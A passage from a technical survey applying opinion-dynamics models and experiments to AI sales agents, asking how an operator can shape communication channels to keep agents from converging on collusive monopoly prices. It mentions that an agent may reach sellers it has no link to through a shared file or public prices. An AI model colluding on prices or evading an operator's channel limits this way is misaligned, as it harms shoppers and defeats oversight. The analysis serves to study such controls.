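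Moreau also observed that more communication can destroy convergence. Suppose agent 1 is at 0, agent 3 is at 1, and agent 2 has two-way exchanges with each of them in turn. These exchanges alone would bring all three together. But suppose agent 2 also reads one-way messages from its next partner before each exchange, until the two nearly agree. The exchange then has almost no effect on either agent. If agent 2 reads for longer before each successive exchange, agents 1 and 3 can stay apart forever.

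The guarantee depends on some balance in who influences whom. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Convergence of type-symmetric and cut-balanced consensus seeking systems*, assume that whenever one part of the group influences the rest, the rest influence that part by at least a fixed proportion in return. They work mainly in continuous time and do not need the minimum weight. Under this assumption alone, every opinion settles at some value, even if the contacts are random or depend on the opinions. Two agents settle at the same value if they are joined by a path of links and the total influence along each link over all time is unlimited. If the total influence between two parts of the group is finite, the two parts end up with different opinions except for special starting opinions.

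A planner can also use one-way links to influence what the group agrees on. If agents 2 to 5 can read only agent 1, which favours selling at cost, they all move towards that price. Once they are close to it, the planner can open every channel and they will stay close. A colluder can use the same method. Jadbabaie and colleagues added a leader with a fixed direction to their model and proved that all the followers converge to that direction if they are linked to the leader often enough, directly or through others. A sales agent that insists on the monopoly price and never listens would therefore bring every always-listening seller linked to it in this way up to that price.

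### Two groups with a thin channel

In the previous section, a planner split the five sales agents into a low camp of two at 0.125 and a high camp of three, which settled at 0.75. Now suppose that the agents always listen. Each puts a total weight of δ on the other camp and the remaining 1 − δ on its own:

```
low(t+1)  = (1 − δ) · low(t)  + δ · high(t)
high(t+1) = (1 − δ) · high(t) + δ · low(t)

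gap(t+1)  = (1 − 2δ) · gap(t)
```

With δ = 0.01, the gap of 0.625 halves in about 34 rounds. With δ = 0.001, halving takes about 346 rounds, which is less than six hours for agents that exchange messages once a minute. In both cases the camps eventually meet at 0.4375, halfway between them.

Closing the channel in only one direction, so that the low camp can read the high camp but not the reverse, makes things worse for shoppers. The high camp never moves, so all five sellers end up at 0.75. The gap between the camps is multiplied by 1 − δ each round, which halves it in about 69 rounds at δ = 0.01.

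A planner who never closes the channel can keep a gap open only by making contact fade quickly. Suppose δ in round t is 1/(2(t+1)²), starting at t = 1. The gap then shrinks by factors of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product after T rounds is (T+2)/(2(T+1)). This product falls towards one half, so half of the gap never closes. If δ is 1/(2(t+1)) instead, it still fades to zero, but too slowly to preserve the gap, which after T rounds is 1/(T+1) of its original size and keeps shrinking towards zero. The weights add up to about 0.32 over all time in the first case and grow without limit in total in the second. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis draw this distinction between finite and infinite total weight.

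An operator can control how often messages get through but has much less control over how much weight an agent gives to a message it reads. If every message carries at least some fixed weight, the total weight stays finite only if messages eventually stop. A quota of one message a week would therefore only slow the agents down.

Holding messages for review does not prevent agreement either, if the delay has an upper limit. Blondel and colleagues proved this for two-way links, and Angeli and Bliman (2005), in *Extension of a result by Moreau on stability of leaderless multi-agent systems*, showed that Moreau's condition for one-way links still guarantees agreement under such delays. Delays that keep growing can prevent agreement. In an example from Blondel and colleagues, two agents at 0 and 1 repeatedly average their own current opinion with an old message from the other. Each moves almost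 all the way to where the other used to be, so they nearly swap places. If they receive fresh messages after 3 rounds, then after another 4, then 5, and so on, a gap of about 0.58 remains forever.

Permanent separation prevents the two camps from reaching agreement. But if the planner keeps them fully apart for 1,000 rounds and then restores the channel, the gap halves every 34 rounds at δ = 0.01, as it would have from the start. The temporary separation only delays agreement by 1,000 rounds.

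### How fast a graph lets opinions converge

The factor 1 − 2δ is an eigenvalue of the matrix W, which holds the agents' weights, with one row per agent. When the agents average, some patterns of opinion change only in size, and the factor by which such a pattern changes is its eigenvalue. Complete agreement has eigenvalue 1, because averaging leaves it unchanged. On a connected graph with fixed two-way weights, every other pattern shrinks as long as agents keep some weight on their own opinions. If they keep at least half their weight on their own opinions, the second-largest eigenvalue is the factor for the disagreement that fades most slowly. In the two-camp example, that pattern has one camp above the eventual consensus and the other below it.

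Algebraic connectivity, written λ2, measures the same thing from the communication graph. To calculate it, write down another matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere. This matrix is the graph's Laplacian, and λ2 is its second-smallest eigenvalue. It is zero exactly when the graph is in separate pieces. If every agent gives weight h to each agent it has a link with and keeps the rest for itself, then for small enough h

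```
second-largest eigenvalue of W = 1 − h · λ2
```

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, survey the wider theory, including what happens when links fail or messages arrive late. For ten agents with h = 0.05, the formula gives these speeds:

| Communication graph for ten agents | Links | λ2 | Rounds for the slowest disagreement to halve |
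|---|---|---|---|
| Shared board, every pair linked | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Coordinator with nine workers | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Two fully linked groups of five, one link between them | 21 | 0.30 | 46 |
| Agents in a line | 9 | 0.10 | 141 |
| Two fully linked groups of five, no link between them | 20 | 0 | never |

The number of links is a poor guide to how quickly agents agree. The two groups joined by a single link have more than twice as many links as the coordinator's star, but their disagreement lasts over three times as long because all influence between the groups has to pass through one pair of agents. The line has the same number of links as the star but is ten times slower. An operator who wants to delay agreement should therefore look for the few links that hold the graph together. But unless λ2 is zero, cutting links only delays agreement.

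Agents in part of the graph can also agree quickly while the whole graph agrees slowly. Inside each fully linked group of five, differences of opinion shrink by about a quarter per round at h = 0.05. A low λ2 therefore would not rule out a cartel that needs only those five.

When the links change from round to round, no single λ2 describes the speed of convergence. A graph that is disconnected in every round has a λ2 of zero each time, but the group may still converge, as in the marketplace that opens one channel a day. Blondel and colleagues instead use the joint spectral radius, which measures the slowest rate at which disagreement can shrink under any order of the permitted weight matrices. It gives a useful bound only if each of those matrices, repeated forever, would bring the group to consensus.

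### Agents that hold on to their starting view

Disagreement can also last without any restriction on contact. Friedkin and Johnsen proposed a model in 1990 in which agents keep returning to the opinion they started with. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes such agents as "anchored" at their initial opinions, which they factor into every round:

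```
x_i(t+1) = (1 − θ_i) · (agent i's weighted average in round t) + θ_i · x_i(0)
```

The stubbornness θ_i lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent averages as in DeGroot's model, and at 1 it never changes its opinion. According to *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (2024), opinions settle if every agent either has some stubbornness or is connected to an agent that does.

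Suppose two sales agents start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, weigh both opinions equally, and have a stubbornness of 0.2. The average is 0.5, so after one round the lower agent is at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 and the higher one is at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. Their average is still 0.5, so every later round gives the same two numbers. Although each agent always hears the other, they remain 0.12 apart, a fifth of their original distance.

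If both agents have stubbornness θ and each puts weight w on the other, the final gap must satisfy

```
gap = (1 − θ)(1 − 2w) · gap + θ · (starting gap)

gap / starting gap = θ / (θ + 2w(1 − θ))
```

With θ = 0.2, reducing w from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the lasting gap from 0.12 to 0.33, and reducing it to 0.01 raises the gap to 0.56. A thin channel only delays agreement among agents without stubbornness, but here it preserves most of the disagreement for as long as it stays thin. Even slight stubbornness has a lasting effect, since about a third of the starting gap survives when θ and w are both 0.01. But if the planner widens the channel again, the gap shrinks to the size it would have had if the channel had always been wide, because the final opinions depend only on the starting opinions, the stubbornness and the current weights.

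Whether disagreement lasts depends largely on what counts as an agent's starting view. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of discussions, each of which starts from the opinions the last one produced. In such a series, the gap between the two sales agents would fall from 0.6 to 0.12, then to 0.024, and on towards zero. An AI agent that rereads its original instructions at every step may behave as if its starting view were permanent, while one that starts each session from its notes on the previous session may drift into agreement. If so, an operator could preserve disagreement by controlling what the agents remember, without changing the communication graph.

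Stubbornness can also help a minority win. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one agent starts at 1 and four start at 0, all with a stubbornness of 0.1. If they only hold discussions, they converge to their average, 0.2. In another version, a vote follows each discussion, its outcome is the median opinion, and any agent too far from that outcome refuses to move in the next discussion. The rule also applies at the start, when the median is 0, so the agent at 1 stays there while the other four rise to about 0.64. The first agent is then close enough to the median to compromise, and the group converges to about 0.71. If 0 meant pricing at cost and 1 meant the monopoly price, four sellers that began at cost would end up nearly three quarters of the way to the monopoly price.

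### A delay in one model and a permanent split in the other

With ε = 0.5, two meetings were enough to split the five sales agents permanently, leaving agents 1 and 2 at 0.125 and agents 3 and 4 at 0.625. If the agents always listen, the same two meetings have no lasting effect. The next conversation between agents 2 and 3 moves both to 0.375, and the group then converges to 0.5.

An agent that always listens behaves like a bounded confidence agent whose ε is larger than the distance between the two most extreme opinions. Lorenz and Urbig's blocking threshold is a difference between two averages, so it can never exceed that distance. Separating these agents temporarily therefore cannot divide them permanently, whatever their starting opinions.

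By Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis's theorem, a split between two groups of agents can last only if the total influence between them is finite. Bounded confidence agents meet this condition on their own once the gap reaches ε, because they then ignore the other side. If agents always listen, the planner has to keep the channel between the groups closed for as long as agreement would do harm.

An accidental message changes nothing between bounded confidence camps that are more than ε apart, but it closes part of the gap between camps that always listen, and the planner cannot reopen that gap by shutting the channel again. Suppose an operator isolates its agents during a month of testing and then connects them for live work. Agents that always listen will start to converge on the day the operator connects them, while agents that ignore distant opinions will stay apart if the month has left their camps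 far enough from each other.

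## Simulations and human experiments on partner choice

The planners in these proofs decide who meets whom, and some also need to know a lot about the agents' opinions. Lorenz and Urbig then simulated groups without a planner, where each agent chooses whom to talk to next by a simple rule based only on its own recent conversations.

### Agents that choose their own partners

A balancing agent that has just compromised with someone above it on the scale next looks for someone below it, and vice versa. A curious agent keeps looking in the direction of its last partner. Agents still meet at random, but two of them compromise only if they are within ε of each other and each is on the side where the other is looking. Because an agent could wait forever for a suitable partner, Lorenz and Urbig added a frustration limit, which is the number of failed meetings with agents within ε that an agent can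 have before it accepts partners on either side. The count resets after every compromise. With a limit of 0, the model is the ordinary one with random meetings.

The phone chain follows the balancing rule almost exactly, because most agents alternate between talking to the neighbour below and the one above. Only the agents at the two ends break the rule, because they have a neighbour on just one side. Balancing should therefore help a group agree even when nobody arranges the meetings.

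To test this, Lorenz and Urbig ran 3,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with new random starting opinions each time. The groups had 50, 100 or 200 agents, μ was 0.2 or 0.5, ε went from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.01, and the frustration limit took seven values from 0 to 32. They also simulated balancing agents in groups of 500 and 1,000. They measured the average size of the largest final cluster, so a few outliers made little difference.

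Balancing made the largest cluster bigger. With μ = 0.5 it did so for every frustration limit above 1, and the effect was stronger for the more cautious agents with μ = 0.2. Curious agents with μ = 0.5 did exactly as well as balancing ones, because two agents that meet halfway end up with the same opinion, and under either rule one then looks for a partner with a higher opinion and the other for a partner with a lower one. The rules differ with μ = 0.2, where curious agents could still help consensus if their frustration limit was high but sometimes prevented it if the limit was middling.

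Lorenz and Urbig explain these results by how clusters form. Opinions gather near each end of the scale, and the two clusters attract agents from the middle. If the middle empties while the clusters are still too far apart to influence each other, the group splits. Balancing agents are harder to draw away. Suppose an agent at 0.5 meets one at 0.3 and then one at 0.7. With μ = 0.2 it moves to 0.46 and then 0.508, while with μ = 0.5 it moves to 0.4 and then 0.55. The smaller steps keep it near the middle, where it can still link the two sides.

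Curious agents help in a different way, by moving through a cluster and out the other side, which requires large steps. Lorenz and Urbig don't say exactly why a medium frustration limit is harmful. Perhaps it lets a cautious agent continue long enough to reach one of the clusters but not long enough to get through it. Both rules also make the group take longer to settle.

A marketplace operator could build either rule into the message system and would only need to know which agent in the last exchange had the higher opinion. But balancing promotes agreement, which an operator worried about collusion usually wants to avoid. Rotating partners so that every agent hears from both sides roughly amounts to balancing. Curiosity works against consensus only for particular combinations of μ and patience, and the operator may be unable to measure μ or set patience. The simulations also stop at ε =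 0.35, so they leave out agents that listen to almost everyone.

Agents can also form habits about whom they talk to. In the model of Thompsky and colleagues, past exchanges raise or lower the chance that two linked agents interact. This changed how long groups took to settle, and the effect differed between dense and sparse networks. On a network of co-authors, many of whom have few links, groups that split formed smaller clusters because each agent had few neighbours close enough to influence it. A sparse communication graph might therefore leave an operator with many small clusters instead of a few large ones.

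### Steering by the strength of links

One-way links let a planner influence what a group agrees on as well as whether it agrees. Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024), in *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, studied a controller that tries to bring a group to consensus at a chosen target by gradually strengthening and weakening links:

```
rate of change of x_i  = (1/k_i) · sum over j of  w_ij · φ(distance from i to j) · (x_j − x_i)

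rate of change of w_ij = speed · (level the controller wants − w_ij)
```

Here w_ij is how strongly agent i listens to agent j, from 0 to 1, and it can differ from w_ji. The function φ describes how influence depends on the distance between two opinions, and k_i is the sum of agent i's weights, including a weight of 1 on itself. The controller has access to every opinion and link strength at all times and can act on every link. Nugent and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and treat them as a starting point.

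They proved that if there are no links at the start, the controller can reach any target between the lowest and highest opinions, provided no gap between neighbours is too wide for influence to cross. Suppose the five sales agents start at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the target is 0.4. The target lies between agent 2 at 0.25 and agent 3 at 0.5. The controller has agent 1 listen to agent 2 until they nearly agree, and brings agents 5 and 4 down towards agent 3 in the same way. It then links agents 2 and 3 so that agent 2 moves one and a half times as fast as agent 3. These two meet at 0.4, and the others follow.

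The agent being listened to stays where it is, so no new gap opens behind it. The controller therefore needs a confidence bound only just above the largest gap, which is 0.25 here, whereas a planner limited to two-way meetings with μ = 0.5 needs a bound above 0.4375.

The target must stay inside the range of current opinions. If all five sellers already favour a price at least halfway to the monopoly price, no change of links will bring them below that. Existing links can also push opinions out of reach of the target, because the controller cannot remove them instantly. Suppose the target is 0.4, one seller is at 0.39, the other four are above 0.6, and they strongly influence the first. They may pull it past 0.4 before the controller can weaken the links, which puts the target permanently out of reach. Nugent and colleagues proved that such starting positions exist for every target strictly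 inside the scale. They also proved that if the target lies strictly between the most extreme opinions, the controller will succeed if it can weaken links fast enough for that starting position. In an example with 50 agents, their proof required a speed of about 1,200, but a speed of 1 was enough.

An operator of AI agents can close a message channel at once, which is an advantage over this controller. But the method also depends on setting the weights precisely, which is harder for an operator.

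Nugent and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that uses only the current state. At each moment, it strengthens everyone's links to agents who would pull the group's weighted average towards the target and weakens links to the rest. The group reached consensus in all 10,000 simulations they ran in which influence fades with distance but never disappears. On the sales agents' scale, the group usually hit targets between about 0.25 and 0.75 almost exactly, but outside that range the error grew steadily as the target became more extreme.

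With a smoothed version of bounded confidence, the same rule failed in both examples shown. In one, half of the agents ended up linked only to agents whose opinions were too distant to affect them, so they stopped changing their opinions. The rule does not depend on φ and can strengthen links that have no effect.

A third method did better by predicting how the whole group would change and adjusting the links in advance. It brought the 50 agents to agreement in about a third of the time needed by the method from the proof, and it had stopped adjusting almost all links well before they agreed. It also changed a great many links at once. To do the same, an operator would need an accurate model of how its agents update.

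Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026) explain in *Speaking of Opinions* that changing agents' opinions directly, as advertising and misinformation do, is far easier than steering them through the communication graph. A controller that can push each agent individually can bring any group to any target on the scale, even one outside the range of starting opinions. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is probably rewriting their instructions, which gives an operator who controls those instructions a stronger tool than the communication graph. A marketplace usually doesn't have that control when sellers bring their own agents.

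### The face-naming game

Experiments with people can show whether limiting contact keeps a real group from settling on a common position. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited players online and had them name a picture of a face. In each round, the computer paired every player with one of their neighbours in a hidden network, and both had 20 seconds to type a name. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody could go into debt. Players then saw their partner's answer and moved on to another partner. They didn't know how many people were playing, how many neighbours they had or whom they were playing with.

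The three networks differed only in who could meet whom. On a ring, each player could meet the two nearest people on each side. In a random network, each player also had four possible partners, but they were scattered around the group. In a fully mixed group, anyone could meet anyone.

| Network | Group sizes | Average share using the most popular name | Did one name take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
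| Ring, four partners each | 24 and 48 | 30% | Never |
| Random, four partners each | 24 and 48 | 33% | Never |
| Fully mixed | 24, 48 and 96 | 96% | In every trial |

In the fully mixed groups of 24, one name had reached over 60% of players by round 12 and everyone between rounds 20 and 22. When players had four partners each, the most popular name never exceeded 45%. The comparison included only 13 trials, just one of them with 96 players, but the gap is so wide that chance is unlikely to explain it. The result also held when players chose from a fixed list of ten names, which rules out that one obvious name had an early advantage.

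The restriction hindered agreement across the whole group but helped small parts of it agree. Some ring groups matched names in half of their meetings by round 4, earlier than the fully mixed groups, because players kept meeting the same few people. Over 25 rounds, a player on the ring met each neighbour about six times, while a player in a fully mixed group of 24 met each of the others about once. An operator who gives each agent a few fixed partners may therefore prevent the whole group from settling on one position but speed up agreement between pairs, and two agents can be enough for collusion.

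The fully mixed groups resemble agents whose operator rotates their partners at random, as Idowu and colleagues recommend. The experiment supports the worry that rotation spreads a position through the whole group. It can't test their argument that rotation makes a secret bargain harder to enforce, because players only lost money by breaking with the popular name.

### Why the camps lasted

The players on the ring did hear their neighbours' names, so their camps can't have lasted for the same reason as bounded confidence camps. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, describes the naming game model that predicted the result. Each agent keeps a list of names. In each exchange, one agent says a name from its list to another. If the listener also has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. An agent that knows only name A therefore needs at least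 two exchanges to switch completely to name B.

This favours whichever name is already common nearby. Suppose an agent that knows only A meets one that knows both A and B. If the first agent speaks, which happens half the time, both end up with only A. If the second speaks, it says A half the time, with the same result. The probability that both end up with only A is therefore 3/4. In a fully mixed group, this advantage leads everyone to adopt the leading name. On a ring or a grid, different names can lead in different areas, and an agent inside one of these areas mostly hears the name it already uses.

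A thin channel may therefore keep groups apart better when agents choose between separate options than when they average. An agent that hears a name from another camp can forget it at the next local match, whereas averaging agents move a little with every message. Even so, the camps may not be permanent. In the model on a square grid, they compete at their borders until one name wins. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of agents, compared with the square root of that number in a fully mixed group. Baronchelli notes that tightly knit communities can slow consensus enormously or prevent it. Centola and Baronchelli's participants played for 25 to 40 rounds, which software agents might complete in a few minutes.

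With 12 players, the type of network made no visible difference, as the model had predicted. Four partners are more than a third of the other players in a group of 12, but only about a sixth in a group of 24. An operator who gives each of ten agents four partners should therefore not expect the separation that Centola and Baronchelli found in larger groups.

In *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with 1,040 people and added a version with meaningful answers. All players first read an account of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. Some then named a face as before, while others tried to match hashtags describing the disaster, on either a ring or a fully mixed network. The face-naming groups behaved much like those in the 2015 experiment. Fully mixed groups also converged faster than ring groups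 on hashtags, but they took longer than they did on names, and the difference between the networks was smaller.

Players were less willing to copy a hashtag than a name, because they had their own ideas about what suited the story. The most successful name, Emily, matched 65% of the times it was used, compared with about 40% for the most successful hashtag. The network also affected what people wrote. Fully mixed groups wrote more about the disaster's causes, which most players already considered central, while ring groups wrote more about its various effects. Priniski and colleagues suggest that repeated success with the same few partners drew players on the ring away from the more obvious answers.

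Sellers have reasons to prefer one price or sales strategy over another, so choosing one is more like choosing a hashtag than naming a face. The network may therefore matter less than the original game suggests. Agents that run on the same model may also share many of those reasons before they exchange any messages. Language models have since played the naming game themselves, which tests more directly how they adopt each other's choices.

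### Groups of seven

In *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics* (Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese, 2022), 2,394 people played in 342 groups of seven. Each group had 50 rounds to agree unanimously on blue or yellow, and players saw only the last choices of the people they were linked to. If a group agreed, each member earned a bonus, which started at 50 cents and fell by a cent each round.

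The groups had either 8 or 14 of the 21 possible links. Most of the networks were random, but some with 8 links had a "dumbbell" shape in which a single person connected two subgroups. In some groups, all members were indifferent between the colours. In others, one member would earn an extra 50 cents for a particular colour, or two members would each earn it for opposite colours.

More links generally led to faster agreement. Among indifferent groups with random networks that had not yet agreed, those with 14 links were about three times as likely to agree at any given point as those with 8. When one member had a preferred colour, the groups with 14 links were over four times as likely to agree. But when two members wanted opposite colours, the extra links made almost no difference. Colluders who still have to settle who gets which customers are in a similar position, so removing some of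 their links might not slow them down.

Fewer links rarely stopped a group from agreeing. Of the 103 groups with one opinionated member, 76% agreed, 5% were still divided after 50 rounds, and the rest ended early because someone left the study. Of the 120 groups with two members who held opposing opinions, 65% agreed and 3% ran out of rounds. Excluding the groups that ended early, about 95% agreed in both cases. Groups in the dumbbell network were not measurably slower to agree than groups in a random network with the same number of links, but with such small groups the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

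When a group with one opinionated member agreed, it chose that member's colour 73% of the time. The member's number of links had no detectable effect on how fast the group agreed. Position may matter more in larger groups. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Kearns and others in which 36 people had to agree on a colour. Groups succeeded in 57% of trials when they were split evenly between two preferences, and in 89% when a minority with a particular preference held the best-connected positions.

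Gaisbauer and colleagues also looked for the rule that individual players followed. For players with no stake in the colour, the best match was to copy the majority of their neighbours and, in a tie, repeat their own last choice, which predicted about three quarters of their decisions. If everyone followed this rule strictly, a dumbbell could stay divided forever, because three blue players who all see each other would always form a local majority, as would three yellow players on the other side. But people sometimes departed from the rule, especially when a stable local majority was not leading the whole group to agree. In simulations of the indifferent groups, the rule matched the results best when each player chose at random 10% of the time. Language models also usually have some randomness in their output, which could break up a division that would last if every agent followed the rule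 strictly.

None of these players had much reason to get around the network. In the face-naming game, they didn't know that anyone was restricting their contacts, and unlike in experiments on price-fixing, nobody lost out when players agreed. The players choosing colours could see greyed-out boxes for the people hidden from them, but they could earn at most a dollar by agreeing, and the game gave them no other way to reach those people. These results therefore show what a restriction does when everyone keeps to it. A sales agent told to maximise its margin may have far more to gain from reaching a seller it has no link to, and it may be able to do so through a shared file or its public prices.

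## Measurements of how language models update

What a planner can force or prevent depends on whether agents update their opinions as the opinion models assume. Researchers can test this on a language model by giving it an opinion, showing it another agent's opinion and recording the opinion it then gives.

### Single exchanges

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) ran this test on eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The models had 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models. A model's opinion was its stated probability that a claim is true. Of the 45 claims, 15 were facts (octopuses have three hearts), 15 were popular myths (goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 were open questions (whether Mars ever had life).

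Each test was a short chat in which the model appeared to have already given an estimate, such as 20%. The next message reported another participant's estimate, such as 80%, and asked for an updated figure. Combining seven starting estimates, seven partner estimates, four wordings and 45 claims gave 8,820 tests per model. In another 315 tests per model, the message only asked the model to reconsider, without mentioning a partner. There were 73,080 tests across all models. To avoid random variation in the results, Dhayalkar calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities it gave to the possible numbers.

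Classical averaging makes three predictions. First, an agent at 0.2 that receives an estimate of 0.8 should end up somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Second, if two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 exchange estimates, their average should remain 0.5. Lorenz and Urbig's pairwise rule guarantees this, but DeGroot's model does so only if all agents have equal influence. Third, an estimate of 0.8 should have the same effect whether it is worded confidently or hesitantly. All eight language models violated the first two predictions, and wording clearly affected most of them.

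| Model | Ended outside the range | Outside it, against the model's own drift | Average size of change in a pair's average | Net change, facts | Net change, myths | Moved away from partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 0.252 | +0.229 | +0.248 | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 0.144 | +0.100 | +0.096 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 0.069 | +0.003 | −0.070 | 8.1% |
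| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 0.086 | +0.069 | −0.025 | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 0.097 | +0.102 | −0.015 | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 0.076 | +0.107 | −0.040 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 0.127 | +0.187 | −0.088 | 14.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 0.100 | +0.050 | −0.084 | 4.7% |

If the models updated by averaging, every cell in the table would be zero. The first column of percentages overstates the partners' effect, because the models also changed their estimates when the message only asked them to reconsider. The next column counts only the cases that went against this solo drift, and every percentage in it is still above zero. An agent isolated in a sandbox may also keep drifting if it keeps re-examining its own position.

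Bounded confidence does not fix the model, because an agent that ignores a distant partner stays where it is, whereas these language models sometimes moved away. Anchoring agents to their starting views, as Friedkin and Johnsen did, doesn't help either, because *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that anchored agents can never leave the range of the group's initial opinions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) extends DeGroot's model with a bias term that does not depend on anyone's starting opinion, and with extra weight for like-minded agents, which resembles a soft version of bounded confidence. But any small fixed weight left on distant opinions would only delay agreement, as a weak link does between camps that always listen to each other.

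Other researchers report that averaging models fit quite well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), both DeGroot's model and the anchored version closely fit groups of five DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5 agents, but they fit Mistral Large agents poorly. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) likewise treats language-model discussions as a case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. These results may be compatible with those of Dhayalkar, who also found that DeGroot's rule predicts single steps reasonably well, but with larger errors in predicting where a group ends up.

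### From exchanges to groups

Dhayalkar next ran 640 groups of 12 real agents across the eight models, for eight rounds each. The agents in each group were connected in a ring, a star, a fully linked network or a "small world", which combines mostly local links with a few long ones. The distance between the highest and lowest opinion grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. It never grew under DeGroot's rule with the same starting points and encounters. On one myth, real Qwen 3B agents lowered their estimates during the discussion, while the rule predicted a rise towards the starting average.

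Changing the network moved a model's final estimate on myths by at most 0.11. Changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

To study larger groups, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a rule and simulated 10,000 agents following it for 30 rounds. In every round, each agent heard one random neighbour. The simulations covered every combination of 27 networks, three starting averages (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), four claims and five shares of stubborn agents, for a total of 1,620 runs per model. The networks' algebraic connectivity, λ2, ranged from 0 to 5.49. For all eight models, connectivity alone explained 0% of the variation in the final average.

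That zero is largely consistent with the classical theory, in which λ2 predicts how fast a group agrees and, under averaging with equal influence, the network does not affect the final average. The starting average, however, mattered much less than the theory predicts. Under averaging, a group that starts 0.4 higher should end 0.4 higher. For the two smallest Qwen models, the difference vanished. For Qwen 7B, Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, between 0.07 and 0.20 of it remained after 30 rounds. Only Qwen 3B behaved roughly as the theory predicts, because its drift was too weak to outweigh the starting average in that time.

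The networks with λ2 = 0 were in separate pieces, but not necessarily two large camps, because a sparse random network usually consists of one big connected group plus some stray agents. Dhayalkar also varied the starting average of the whole population, not of each piece separately. The simulations therefore don't directly test what happens to two isolated camps with different views, although the measured drift allows a prediction.

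The drift led several simulated groups to false conclusions. Groups of the two smallest Qwen models came to believe the myths on every network, as did groups in 83% of the Qwen 7B runs and 88% of the Gemma 3 runs. Groups of the other four models rejected the myths. In single exchanges, Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 drifted slightly away from believing myths on average, but the simulations used only two of the 15 myths (that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains). A model's average drift across many claims is therefore a poor guide to its drift on any one of them.

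The wording of messages had larger effects than the structure of the network. With the same network, starting opinions and encounters, simulated Qwen 3B groups ended at an average opinion of 0.30 when partners sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure. The fixed forms that Reid and colleagues recommend for messages between agents could therefore change the average opinion a group settles on without removing any links. Each model would need testing to see whether that change helps, since assertive wording raised the final average for Qwen 1.5B and lowered it for the other seven models.

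### Speed and destination

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed one of eight topics, such as bitcoin or veganism, in ordinary text for 80 rounds. The researchers prompted each agent to start for, neutral or against, and specified how much it should rely on its own previous view. A separate model scored every message on a scale from against to for.

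The agents usually reached consensus, and disagreement shrank by a roughly constant proportion per round, as it does under averaging. But DeGroot's formula correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the shift was towards being in favour.

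The network did predict how quickly disagreement shrank. Yazici and colleagues used the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix to calculate how many rounds disagreement should take to halve, and the observed times matched closely across 110 experiments. This may be partly because the researchers prompted agents to weight opinions much as DeGroot's committee members do. When the prompts no longer specified how much weight agents should put on their own views, the final disagreement was twice as large.

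A small change to the two-camp example shows how the network can control the speed at which beliefs change but not where they end up. The two camps still always listen and put weight δ on each other, but each round now also raises every agent's belief by b. This b is the update bias, the average change that an exchange makes to an agent's belief, whatever the partners believed beforehand.

```
low(t+1)     = (1 − δ) · low(t)  + δ · high(t) + b
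high(t+1)    = (1 − δ) · high(t) + δ · low(t)  + b

gap(t+1)     = (1 − 2δ) · gap(t)
average(t+1) = average(t) + b
```

The channel affects only the gap and the bias affects only the average, until the agents reach the end of the scale.

### Two isolated groups with the same bias

If the channel is closed (δ = 0) and the groups start at 0.3 and 0.7 with an update bias of +0.02 per round, the higher group reaches 1 after 0.3 / 0.02 = 15 rounds and the lower group after 0.7 / 0.02 = 35. Both groups end at 1, the monopoly price on the sales agents' scale, without exchanging any messages with each other. If they had been in full contact from the start, they would have met at 0.5 and reached 1 after 25 rounds, so separation delayed the lower group by 10 rounds and sped up the higher group by 10.

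A real model's bias varies with the claim, the wording and the current belief, and it may fade before the belief reaches the end of the scale. Simulated groups of the smallest Qwen model, for example, stopped at about 0.95 under neutral wording. The argument holds as long as the bias draws agents towards the same final belief wherever they start. These experiments did not measure whether models have such a bias about prices, so the example shows only how separation could fail, and the figure of 0.02 is illustrative.

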